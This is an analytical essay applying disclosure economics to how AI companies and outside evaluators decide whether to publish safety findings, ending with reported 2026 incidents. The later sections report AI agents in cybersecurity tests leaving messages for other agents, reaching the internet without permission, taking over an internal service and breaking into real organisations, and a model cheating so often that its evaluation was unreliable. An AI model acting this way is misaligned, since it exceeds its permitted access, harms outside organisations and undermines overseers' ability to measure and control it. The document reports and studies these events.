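Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a company's new model is safe, and the company wants that figure to be as high as possible. It can run a test that yields a result half the time. The result is correct 80% of the time, so a favourable result raises outsiders' confidence to 80% and an unfavourable one lowers it to 20%. Running the test is as bad for the company as losing three points of confidence.

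If the company must publish any result it gets, favourable and unfavourable results are equally likely and average 50%, which is what the company has without testing. Testing would leave it three points worse off on average, so it does not test.

If the company may keep quiet, it publishes favourable results and hides unfavourable ones. Outsiders understand this, and Xu and Suen's formula puts their confidence after silence at

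(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (2 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 40%.

A company that skips the test stays at 40%. One that runs it averages 50%, or 47% after the cost of the test, so the company tests. Outsiders then see a favourable result a quarter of the time, whereas under the duty to publish they never see a result. The company would prefer the duty because it could then skip the test without arousing suspicion.

Xu and Suen cite two earlier papers with similar conclusions. In 1994, Steven Shavell showed that buyers and sellers learn more about a product's value before a sale if disclosure is voluntary. In 2009, Matthias Dahm and colleagues showed that forcing drug companies to publish their clinical trials can deter them from running trials. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite had already studied the link between disclosure and gathering evidence in a 1985 paper, and Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell studied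 it for product risks in 2012.

Penalties for hiding evidence can have the same effect as a duty to publish. In the example, an expected penalty of 30 points or more would stop the company from hiding any result, and therefore from testing. Xu and Suen also find that a higher penalty can lead to more hiding. It discourages investigation, so outsiders assume that those who stay silent don't know anything, which makes it easier to hide bad news by staying silent.

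The argument depends on several conditions that often fail, including that each point of confidence is worth the same to the company. If a regulator approved only models at least 60% likely to be safe, it would reject the untested model, while a test would give the company a 25% chance of approval even if it had to publish every result. The company would then test whenever approval was worth more than four times the cost of the test.

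The company in the example also gains nothing from knowing about a fault. A real company may want to repair its model before customers or attackers find the problem, which gives it a reason to test under any publication rule. If outsiders can see whether the company tested, a regulator can also require it to test, as well as to publish the results. The argument is therefore strongest against a duty to publish that leaves the company free to choose what to look for.

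### When several people search

*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) suggests that outside testers would lead a company's own researchers to search less. In the model, experts each pay for evidence and then show it or hide it, caring only about what a decision maker comes to believe. An expert gains from searching only if it turns up something they will disclose, so evidence that a colleague is sure to block is worth no more to the searcher than no evidence.

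Adding another expert reduces each expert's incentive to search. In the last example, a company that skips its test suffers because outsiders wrongly suspect it of hiding bad news. A second tester's independent evidence partly corrects this suspicion. Suppose the second tester also wants the model to look safe and has an equally good test. A company that skips its own test can now expect outsiders' confidence to average 41.3% instead of 40%, so testing raises that average by 8.7 points instead of 10.

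A hostile tester who publishes only bad results has nearly the same effect, with an average of 41.1% and testing worth 8.9 points. The loss is small here, and two tests would normally tell outsiders more than one. But Kartik and colleagues show that a decision maker can sometimes learn more from one biased expert than from several, even when the others have opposing interests. Their result depends on the experts valuing each change in belief equally, as the company does in the example.

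Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, conclude that when more people could disclose evidence, each is less willing to do so if disclosure has drawbacks for them, and more willing if concealment does. A large team in which anyone may publish could therefore disclose less than expected if publishing damages a person's career. Protecting people who publish, or penalising those who hide evidence, would make the additional people more useful.

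### Opposed interests as a spur to search

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about opposing sides because the decision maker in its model can pay them. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model, which fits a company deciding when to release a product.

Suppose the company can delay a new model, release it early or keep to the schedule. Evidence of a serious fault favours a delay, and evidence of unusual safety favours an early release. If both kinds turn up, or neither does, the company keeps to the schedule. Somebody who spends effort K looking for either kind finds it half the time. The company can tie rewards to its decision, but not to effort or to the evidence itself.

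With these numbers, no combination of rewards makes it worthwhile for one person to look for both kinds of evidence. Someone who looks only for faults changes the schedule half the time, and so does someone who looks for both, because the two kinds often cancel each other out.

Giving two people opposite tasks solves the problem. The researcher earns a reward if the company delays the model, and the developer earns one if the company releases it early. Each earns the reward when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens a quarter of the time, so a reward of 4K is enough to cover the search cost, K, on average.

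In this model nobody can conceal evidence. If the developer could block half of the researcher's findings, the researcher would win only an eighth of the time and would need a reward of 8K to make searching worthwhile. If the developer could block them all, no reward for a delay would be large enough. The advantage of opposing sides therefore depends on each side being able to show its evidence to the decision-maker.

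Once the researcher has shown a serious fault, the developer can no longer win an early release and can at best restore the original schedule. Beniers and colleagues show that the developer will keep looking only if the company also pays for restoring the schedule. If the two search in turn, the company can set the second person's reward after seeing what the first one found.

Disagreement can also motivate people without special rewards. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) describes an adviser and a decision maker who want the same thing but start with different opinions. For example, both might want safeguards that match a model's true risk, but the adviser thinks the risk is higher. On some scale, the decision maker's initial estimate of the risk is 0 and the adviser's is μ. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the true risk.

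If everyone will see the evidence, finding it is worth

(σ₀² − σ̃²) + μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ²

to the adviser. Here σ₀² is the variance of each person's initial belief, σ̃² is the variance that remains after the evidence, and ρ is the weight that the evidence gets against initial opinion. The first term is the benefit of knowing more. The rest is what Che and Kartik call the persuasion motive, since the adviser expects the evidence to bring the decision maker round.

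If σ₀² = 1 and evidence and opinion get equal weight, σ̃² and ρ are both ½. Evidence is then worth 0.5 to an adviser who agrees with the decision maker, 1.25 to one whose opinion differs by μ = 1, and 3.5 if μ = 2. Advisers who can hide evidence have another reason to look for it. If they show none, the decision maker suspects them of hiding it and leans away from their view.

The disadvantage is that an adviser with strong opinions withholds some of the evidence against those opinions. A researcher convinced that a model is dangerous would search hard but might withhold results showing that it was safe. Che and Kartik show that the decision maker still does better with an adviser who disagrees slightly than with one who agrees completely.

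An adviser who wants a different decision regardless of the truth has no persuasion motive, because that adviser does not expect the evidence to be favourable. In the example, public evidence is worth only 0.5 to such an adviser. A company that wants thorough searches should therefore prefer researchers who expect to find problems over those who only want the product delayed.

### When a manager can overrule the search

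A researcher often works for a manager who can reject the researcher's proposals. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, compare this arrangement with one in which the researcher has the final say. Both parties may investigate a set of possible projects, and each has a favourite. The researcher gains b from their own favourite and, on average, only a fraction β of b from the manager's.

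Let E be the probability that the manager learns which projects are good. If the manager has the final say, the researcher's discovery matters only when the manager has learned nothing, so it is worth (1 − E)b. If the researcher has the final say, it is worth (1 − βE)b. With E = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the discovery is worth 0.5b in the first case and 0.8b in the second. The manager also investigates less after handing over authority, which further increases the researcher's incentive to investigate.

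The right to overrule has little effect if the manager lacks the knowledge to use it. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. A research director who must approve forty papers a month but has time to read five has formal authority over all of them, but the researchers have real authority over most. Aghion and Tirole show that overloading managers in this way can encourage subordinates to take initiative. Requiring several managers to agree before they intervene can do the same. The consensus rule is the reverse, since it requires everyone's agreement to release a finding rather than to block it.

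Authority also affects what the researcher tells the manager beforehand. A well-informed manager is more likely to overrule, so a researcher under a manager's control shares early information only if β is greater than the researcher's own chance of success. With β = 0.4 and a 50% chance of success, the researcher would withhold it. A researcher with the final say can share it without the risk of being overruled. Vetoes over safety findings might therefore reduce reporting inside a company as well as publication outside it.

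Aghion and Tirole discuss an exception that a referee suggested. Suppose the researcher knows of an easy project, such as publicising an old and trivial flaw, that is worth 0.6b to them but harms the company. A researcher with complete freedom can fall back on this project, so finding something better adds only 0.4b. A discovery is worth 0.9b under a manager who would forbid the easy project and has only a 10% chance of knowing enough to overrule anything else. Aghion and Tirole propose ruling out the harmful project and leaving the researcher free to choose among the others.

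Che and Kartik reach a different conclusion about authority from Aghion and Tirole. In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser with the final say can act on opinion alone and no longer needs evidence to persuade anyone. With μ = 1, evidence is worth 1.25 to an adviser who must persuade the decision maker and 0.5 to one who decides. The conclusions differ because Aghion and Tirole's manager and researcher both choose to do nothing when neither has learned anything, so authority makes no difference in that case. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani likewise found that taking advice from a biased expert may often work better than letting the expert decide.

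These results concern the right to make a decision, such as whether to release a model, not the right to publish. A researcher who could stop a release on a hunch might gather less evidence than one who had to convince the company's board. But a researcher who can publish without colleagues' consent still has to convince readers. In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser gains nothing from evidence that stays hidden, so if a colleague blocked half of the findings at random, the incentive to look for them would fall by about half.

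### Committees and costly checking

Sometimes the people who vote on a finding must first decide whether to check it. Suppose three reviewers, who all want to publish sound findings and reject mistaken ones, can each spend a week on the evidence. That week matters only if the reviewer's vote decides the outcome. If each of the other two independently votes to publish with the probability shown, the chance of this is:

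| Chance that another reviewer votes to publish | One vote is enough | Majority | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% |

When most findings look sound, requiring unanimity gives each reviewer the strongest incentive to check. But it gives researchers less incentive to search for problems, because a finding gets past three such reviewers only 51% of the time. A company may therefore have to choose between careful checking by reviewers and greater effort by researchers.

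Nicola Persico (2004) and Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv (in several papers up to 2008) studied committees whose members must acquire their own information. According to Blanes i Vidal and Möller's *Decision Making and Implementation in Teams*, Gerardi and Yariv argue that a committee may acquire more information if it commits in advance to decisions that will look inefficient later. For example, a committee that threatens to reject all unchecked findings would lose some sound ones, but it would give reviewers a reason to check them.

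Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, explains that the rule that helps a public institution make the best use of existing information is often not the rule that gets people to collect information. An institution usually has only one rule for both purposes.

### Hiding a finding to keep colleagues working

In Blanes i Vidal and Möller's theory, a team chooses one of two projects and then works on it. Everyone wants the better project, but people work harder on a project they believe in. A member who learns that the favourite project is flawed may therefore keep quiet to avoid discouraging the others. This reason for silence involves neither blame nor conflicting interests.

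Suppose two researchers plan to build safeguard A, which they believe has an 80% chance of suiting the model. Each unit of work on A produces a benefit of 10 if A suits the model and 4 if it doesn't, so they expect 8.8 on average. One of them then discovers that A doesn't suit the model and that safeguard B would produce 5 per unit. Each researcher receives half the total benefit, minus e²/2 for doing e units of work, so each chooses e to equal half the benefit they expect from a unit of work.

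If the discoverer speaks up, the two switch to B and each does 2.5 units of work, and the discoverer's payoff is 9.4. If the discoverer says nothing, the colleague does 4.4 units on A and the discoverer does 2. The discoverer's payoff is then 10.8, provided that such discoveries are rare enough for the colleague to infer nothing from the silence. Silence reduces the pair's combined payoff from 18.8 to 13.9.

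Concealing unwelcome evidence can occasionally help a team, because people who share the benefits of their work tend to work too little, and false optimism makes them work harder. But Blanes i Vidal and Möller show that members want to conceal more than is good for the team. Paying people to reveal unwelcome evidence solves only part of the problem. Giving the decision to an outsider can restore full sharing, but the outsider must sometimes make choices that are second-best for the team.

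A right to publish would not help the colleague in this example, who does not know there is anything to publish. The discoverer has the evidence and prefers to hide it, even though releasing it would harm nobody's reputation.

### Agreement and conflict with the theory of teams

The theories mostly agree that a veto discourages search when its holder stands to lose from the findings. A manager with different priorities, an opposing advocate and an embarrassed developer all make a discovery less likely to benefit the person who made it. This supports the earlier calculation, in which a veto cut the incentive to red-team a colleague's model from 0.20 to 0.025.

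Economic theories disagree about whether full disclosure encourages effort. In the theory of teams, hiding results protects people who shirk, so people have the strongest incentive to improve when all results are disclosed. When effort only reveals what is already true, people search partly because they can hide findings they don't like. A company that wants its researchers to run routine tests on finished models may therefore have to order the tests, since a promise to publish every result could discourage researchers from running them voluntarily. The promise discourages researchers less when a discovery demonstrates their skill.

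The ranking of the unilateral and leader rules changes too. In the example of Maya and Tom, both rules gave a leader the same incentive for self-improving work. But in the trial of the detection method, a researcher who decides alone, as under the leader rule, has nearly twice the incentive of one whose colleague can also publish, as under the unilateral rule.

The case for a consensus rule also changes. Onuchic and Ramos base it on work that improves colleagues' results, but Che and Kartik's persuasion motive suggests that having to persuade someone can be useful even if the work does nothing for that person. It is useful only if evidence can change the person's mind. Researchers may search more thoroughly when they have to persuade a developer who sincerely doubts that the model lies than when no developer is involved, but not when the developer knows that it lies and wants to hide the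 logs.

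## How AI companies decide whether to publish safety research

In the theory, a colleague such as the developer who trained the model can veto publication. At large AI companies, managers and reviewers who took no part in the research can also block a paper, even if all its authors want to publish it. The theory can include these people as team members with their own outcome values. A lawyer's values might depend on the risk of a lawsuit, and a product manager's on sales.

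Most of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from current and former employees who talked to journalists, so the picture is patchy.

| Company | Who must approve a paper | Delay | Closest decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Several people besides the authors | Six months for some papers | Chain of vetoes |
| OpenAI | Several reviewers, whose identity is not public | Not public | Probably a chain of vetoes |
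| Meta (FAIR laboratory) | Internal reviewers, who became stricter in 2025 | Not public | Probably a chain of vetoes |
| Anthropic | Not public | Not public | Unknown |

When people review a paper one after another and each can veto it, the process follows the consensus rule, because none of them can publish the paper alone. The press reports mention no exemption for safety findings.

### Google DeepMind's approvals and embargoes

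On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the new policy as a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement to get several approvals. The Financial Times's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

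Some of the scientists said that DeepMind was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or that showed Google's Gemini models doing worse than rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind also blocked some papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid looking hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions unpublished research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. However, a person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company does not block papers on security vulnerabilities. DeepMind acknowledged the policy change but said that it still shared a lot of research and had to balance this against its strategic and competitive interests.

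Much of the criticism was about useful technology rather than safety. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily under the new rules. The papers on weaknesses in Gemini and its rivals are closer to safety findings, although a weakness could be harmless, such as a poor score in mathematics.

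The reported blocking of papers about rivals complicates one of the simpler cases for the unilateral rule. A researcher who tests another company's model harms a developer who works elsewhere and has no veto. But if the researcher's managers want to avoid a quarrel with that company, they may use their veto much as the developer would.

One scientist described being barred from publishing as a "career killer". In the theory it should not be, because observers who know about a veto allow for it when they judge a researcher, so the researcher's average reputation stays the same. The complaint makes more sense if outsiders do not know how strict the review is.

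In the example of Maya and Tom, Maya's expected reputation under the consensus rule is 0.6. Suppose the observer wrongly believes that Maya can publish alone. The observer then takes silence as proof that her half is bad, and her expected reputation falls to 0.36, the chance that both halves are good and the report is published. Her incentive to work rises from 0.075 to 0.12, because she now gains reputation only if the report is published. But her expected reputation would be 0.6 at a company where she actually could publish alone, so she has a good reason to leave.

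Outsiders can more easily notice that a company is withholding safety information when it has promised to publish it. Fortune (2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise, made at an international summit in 2024, to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. They objected that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without key safety information. Google said it was meeting its commitments. A research paper under embargo is unlikely to prompt such a letter, because few people outside the company know it exists.

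Google's disputes over review go back to at least December 2020, when managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. It also said Gebru had resigned, but she said Google had fired her. The paper still came out in March 2021. Some of its authors worked at the University of Washington, where Google had no veto.

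### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects on the economy. WIRED cited four sources, according to CleanTechnica (2025), which also includes OpenAI's reply that it had only expanded its economic research team's scope.

At least two OpenAI employees had left over the issue, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who now works at the nonprofit evaluator METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* says he left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

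The dispute shows how the choice of reviewer can matter, although a forecast of job losses is not a safety finding in the sense used here, because AI could replace workers while doing what its developers intended. Until October 2024, OpenAI's economic research was the responsibility of a team led by Miles Brundage that studied how ready the world was for advanced AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding that team and giving the economic work to its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who previously worked in political damage control.

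Someone in Lehane's position has more to lose from an alarming forecast than a head of research does. Gizmodo notes that under Chatterji the team reported that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, which is good news for OpenAI. This doesn't prove that Lehane or Chatterji blocked a paper. The team may have had more favourable results to publish, or its wider scope may have left less time for studies of job losses.

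When Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that the company was now so prominent, and its publications "reviewed from so many different angles", that it was hard to publish on every important topic. His remark is more consistent with several reviewers in turn being able to block a paper than with one person deciding, but the order of the reviews and who makes the final decision are not public.

OpenAI also brings in university economists part-time to "lead their own work". A visitor with a permanent university post has less to fear from a dispute with the company than an employee does. But researchers can be free to choose a topic without having the right to publish what they find, and the effect on effort depends mainly on the right to publish.

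### Meta and Anthropic

In 2025, Meta introduced a stricter internal review for publications from FAIR, its long-standing laboratory for fundamental AI research, which had published much of its work openly. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* attributes the story to six people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Some employees saw the review as a limit on their scientific freedom. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered stepping down, partly because of the review and partly because Meta had appointed a different chief scientist for its new superintelligence laboratory.

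According to heise online's *FAIR*, the aim was partly to stop other companies from benefiting from Meta's results, but a Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented researchers from publishing.

Both accounts could be true. A review process can keep papers from the public without rejecting any if it is so tedious that researchers stop submitting minor results. Suppose that publishing a small finding would add 0.1 to a researcher's reputation and that reviewers approve 60% of submissions. Submitting the finding is then worth 0.06 on average, so the researcher will not submit it if the paperwork is a greater burden than that. The company could then honestly say that it had rejected no such findings, because it never received them.

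Anthropic has not said publicly who approves its papers. It has published results that reflected badly on it, including its accounts of the Claude models' break-ins, so whoever decides does not block all bad news. These publications do not show whether one researcher can insist on releasing a damaging result or every manager must agree, and outsiders cannot compare the published results with the unpublished ones.

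### How several reviewers affect effort

The formulas used for Maya and Tom also apply to a longer chain of vetoes. Suppose that each person who must agree, including the researcher, has a 0.6 chance of liking the result, independently of the others. Shirking lowers the researcher's own chance to 0.4 and leaves the others' chances alone. With n people in the chain, the team publishes with probability 0.6ⁿ, and the researcher's incentive to work is

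0.2 × 0.6ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.6ⁿ).

| People who must agree | Share of results published | Observer's estimate of the researcher after silence | Incentive to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the researcher alone) | 60% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.38 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.49 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.54 | 0.020 |

Each additional reviewer cuts the incentive by roughly half or more. With four people in the chain, an observer learns so little about the researcher from silence that the observer's estimate is close to 0.6, its value with no information.

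The second reviewer does this damage only by objecting to papers the first would approve. If a manager, a lawyer and a press officer all judge a paper by its effect on the company's share price, and agree about that effect, they block no more papers than one of them would alone. At DeepMind, papers reportedly met objections for being too useful to competitors, too unflattering to Gemini or too hostile to a rival, so a paper that passed on one count might fail on another.

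The incentive to red-team falls more, because some reviewers are more likely to object when a search succeeds. In the earlier red-teaming example, the researcher's incentive was only 0.025 under the developer's veto. Adding one independent reviewer who approves 60% of papers reduces it to 0.012.

Delay also lowers the reward for a finding. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else will publish the same result first. After a six-month embargo, the researcher has a 53% chance of still being first. A safety finding may lose value faster than most research, because the company may replace the model it describes before publication. But a delay also gives the developer time to fix the fault, which could lead it to approve a paper it would probably have vetoed.

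The theory's argument for the consensus rule also fits these reviewers poorly, because it depends on work that helps the veto holder. Maya can check Tom's code, but she can do little for a lawyer worried about lawsuits or a manager worried about competitors, except choose a safer topic.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Companies also let outside organisations test their models under contracts that determine who may publish the results. METR (2026) discloses the main terms under which it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report. OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, but METR could freely publish the parts that depended only on information that had become public.

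Under its contract with OpenAI, METR could unilaterally publish conclusions based on public information, but it needed OpenAI's consent to publish conclusions based on private information.

METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI would check for confidential material and not judge the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or soften its tone. It had worked under the same approval requirement when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Lucas Sato of METR said the published version of the August 2025 GPT-5 report left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions.

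OpenAI approved some unwelcome results for publication. For example, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The cheating was so common that METR could not measure the model's abilities reliably. METR estimated that the model could complete 11-hour software tasks about half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

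OpenAI did not veto everything unfavourable. But readers cannot tell from the reports it approves how it treats those it dislikes most, and METR warns them not to mistake this kind of evaluation for robust formal oversight. The warning is useful because the theory assumes that observers know the decision rule, and METR's readers know much more about the rule than DeepMind's or Meta's readers do.

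METR could avoid the veto by refusing private information, but it would then have less to report. For GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a version with fewer safeguards and answers to questions about OpenAI's internal practices. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which METR wrote in partnership with the developers. The other three had no company involvement and cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR has to choose between more freedom to publish and better material, which is similar to choosing between releasing a larger share of a team's findings and having more findings to release.

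### A report that companies could not veto

METR had more independence in early 2026, when it assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but lacked the means to make such an operation hard to stop. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

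The companies still had some control:

- Each could remove or anonymise its own non-public information. METR mentioned a removal in the report only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- Each could leave the exercise silently at any time before it approved the use of its information.

The first of these lets companies block evidence but not conclusions. METR could still write that it considered a risk serious, though perhaps without the facts that would convince a reader. METR says that companies removed some interesting supporting details but, apart from the removals its report points out, nothing else important to its conclusions.

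Companies' ability to leave silently matters more for the theory because it can prevent unravelling. If METR named every company that joined and later left, readers would suspect the worst of those that left, so a company with moderately bad results would do better to stay. But when companies can leave silently, readers cannot tell a company that left from one that never joined.

Still, offering such an exit can make sense because a company that could not leave might never have joined. Similarly, in Xu and Suen's model, a duty to publish can stop a company from testing its product. METR calls the pilot a step forward and wants clearer standards for what later assessments disclose.

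METR also describes company influence that no contract required. It needs good relations with the companies, and this affected how readily it challenged their deletions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Some of this is ordinary caution, but an evaluator that wants to work with a company again has a reason to be lenient even when nobody can veto its report.

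Money is a smaller part of the problem. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew partly on non-public documents that Anthropic supplied. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk in that area.

Individual evaluators have less freedom than their organisation. METR (2026), describing how it protects confidential information, tells staff not to base comments about AI companies on non-public information. They may repeat a specific published result, such as one company's model scoring higher than another's, but should leave sweeping judgements about what a company can do to official statements. A METR researcher who privately disagrees with an official report therefore has no right to publish the evidence unilaterally.

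For other evaluators, too, an invitation to test a model does not by itself bring a right to publish the findings. Google DeepMind (2025) names Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, among the outside experts that examine its systems, and describes a partnership with the UK's AISI. Readers can infer little from this list of partners about the rule for deciding what is published.

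UK AISI's report on the cybersecurity exercise of July 2026 shows that the institute can publish findings that embarrass a company. UK AISI also summarises a Canadian proposal that evaluators should explain their aims and methods as openly as possible but withhold a few dangerous details. Under that approach, evaluators would withhold details because they endanger the public, not because they embarrass the company, though an outsider who sees only the gap may find it hard to tell which reason applied.

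University researchers who want a company's data can face similar terms. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) say in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that academic partnerships typically limit access tightly and require the company to approve publication.

### When two companies test each other

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published their results simultaneously. This kind of exchange offers companies a way to publish findings about each other's models without the fear of looking hostile.

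An exchange can succeed where a single paper would not. Suppose a company gains 2 from exposing a rival's faults and loses 3 when its own are exposed. If the rival would retaliate, publishing alone leaves the company worse off by 1, and a cautious manager would block the paper. If both companies in an exchange also earn credit worth 2 for openness, each gains 1 overall. Publishing at the same time also prevents either company from reading the other's report first and then withholding its own or making it harsher.

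Both companies must agree to an exchange of this kind before it starts. The terms could require them to check each other's drafts or remove certain results, even if they write separate reports.

Researchers also have more reason to search for a good finding if both companies commit to publishing before anyone knows the results, because they can expect it to be published. If either company can withdraw after seeing the results, the researchers face the same veto as before. Announcing a fixed publication date may deter withdrawal, since a company that withdrew afterward would attract suspicion.

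The exchange covered models that were already public, so outsiders could repeat at least some of the tests without either company's permission. This weakens any veto, because a company gains little by hiding a fault that a university laboratory is likely to find within a month. The gain is much larger when only the company's own staff can detect the fault, such as a problem in an unreleased model or in how the company monitors its own agents.

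### Counting papers is not measuring effort

If publication rules affect researchers' effort, they should eventually change how much safety research companies produce. Strauss and colleagues counted generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

| | Five companies | Six universities |
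|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 383 | 795 |
| Other generative AI papers | 2,157 | 6,104 |
| Safety and reliability share | 15% | 12% |

The companies published fewer safety papers than the universities, but safety papers made up a slightly larger share of the companies' output. Both shares depend on how Strauss and colleagues classified papers. They used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help decide from titles and abstracts which papers were about safety or reliability, and they included work on bias and on the effects of AI products in use.

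Company research increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liability. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial reasons to avoid research that could hurt their products. A veto on publication would lower the number of such papers, but so would a lack of interest, and the universities' share was not much higher.

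After dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, Strauss and colleagues also found that the companies' general AI papers averaged about 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities'. Part of the gap must come from the companies' greater resources and fame. Still, a researcher who joins a company gains a large audience but needs the company's permission to reach it, so a veto might matter a great deal to them.

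None of this measures effort. The number of papers depends on three things at once:

papers published = effort × findings per unit of effort × share of findings released.

Suppose a company used to publish all 20 of its findings each year, and publishes 16 a year after it introduces a stricter review. Whether its researchers are producing fewer findings depends on the share that the review releases. If it releases 80%, they are still producing 20 a year. If it releases half, they are producing 32, and the stricter rule may have made them work harder. If it releases 95%, they are producing about 17, and the rule may have discouraged them.

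Paper counts also do not directly measure safety findings. Many safety papers propose a method without reporting a fault in any existing system, and many faults appear only in system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's abilities and risks. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards. They also did not collect papers directly from Meta's website, so they probably undercounted company research.

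Private company records would provide better evidence, such as how many safety projects researchers begin, how many hours and how much computing time they use, and how many papers they submit for review. With such records from DeepMind, which tightened its rules, and from a company whose rules stayed the same, an economist could compare how many searches for faults researchers began before and after the change. Counts of published papers cannot replace that comparison, and Strauss and colleagues' data end in March 2025, the month before the Financial Times reported DeepMind's new rules.

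## How AI companies decide whether to disclose incidents

AI companies can keep a research paper quiet more easily than an incident. If a company blocks a paper, outsiders may never learn what was in it. But when an AI model breaks into another organisation's systems, the victim may notice, the people whose data leaked may have a right to know, and the law may require a report.

Blame is also harder to assign for an incident. The people who trained the model, built the test, ran it and monitored it may all have contributed, and they may work for different organisations. Some people involved, such as the victim, can disclose it without anyone's permission, while company employees may need each other's consent.

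In 2026, models from at least four companies entered real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were supposed to attack only simulated networks.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to disclose the incident, announcing on 16 July that it had detected an intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack. The company had told law enforcement agencies but did not know which model had been used.

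The agents belonged to OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents. The next day, the two companies compared evidence and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention several earlier warnings, which appeared five weeks later in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report:

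- In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to a cybersecurity test in which agents were misusing an internal software service. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the service. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
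- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Axios put the early warnings in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The July announcement may have omitted them without anyone vetoing their disclosure. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, so the people writing the first announcement may not have known about all the warnings either. The technical report still withholds the name of one affected organisation.

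OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly only two days after its own alert, but this is weak evidence of what it would do if nobody else knew. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they might well have identified OpenAI without its help.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's case is more informative because its victims apparently had not noticed anything. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says staff began checking old tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day they had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

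On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular, the partner that had built the tests, and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two, neither of which had detected the intrusion. Anthropic told the public on 30 July.

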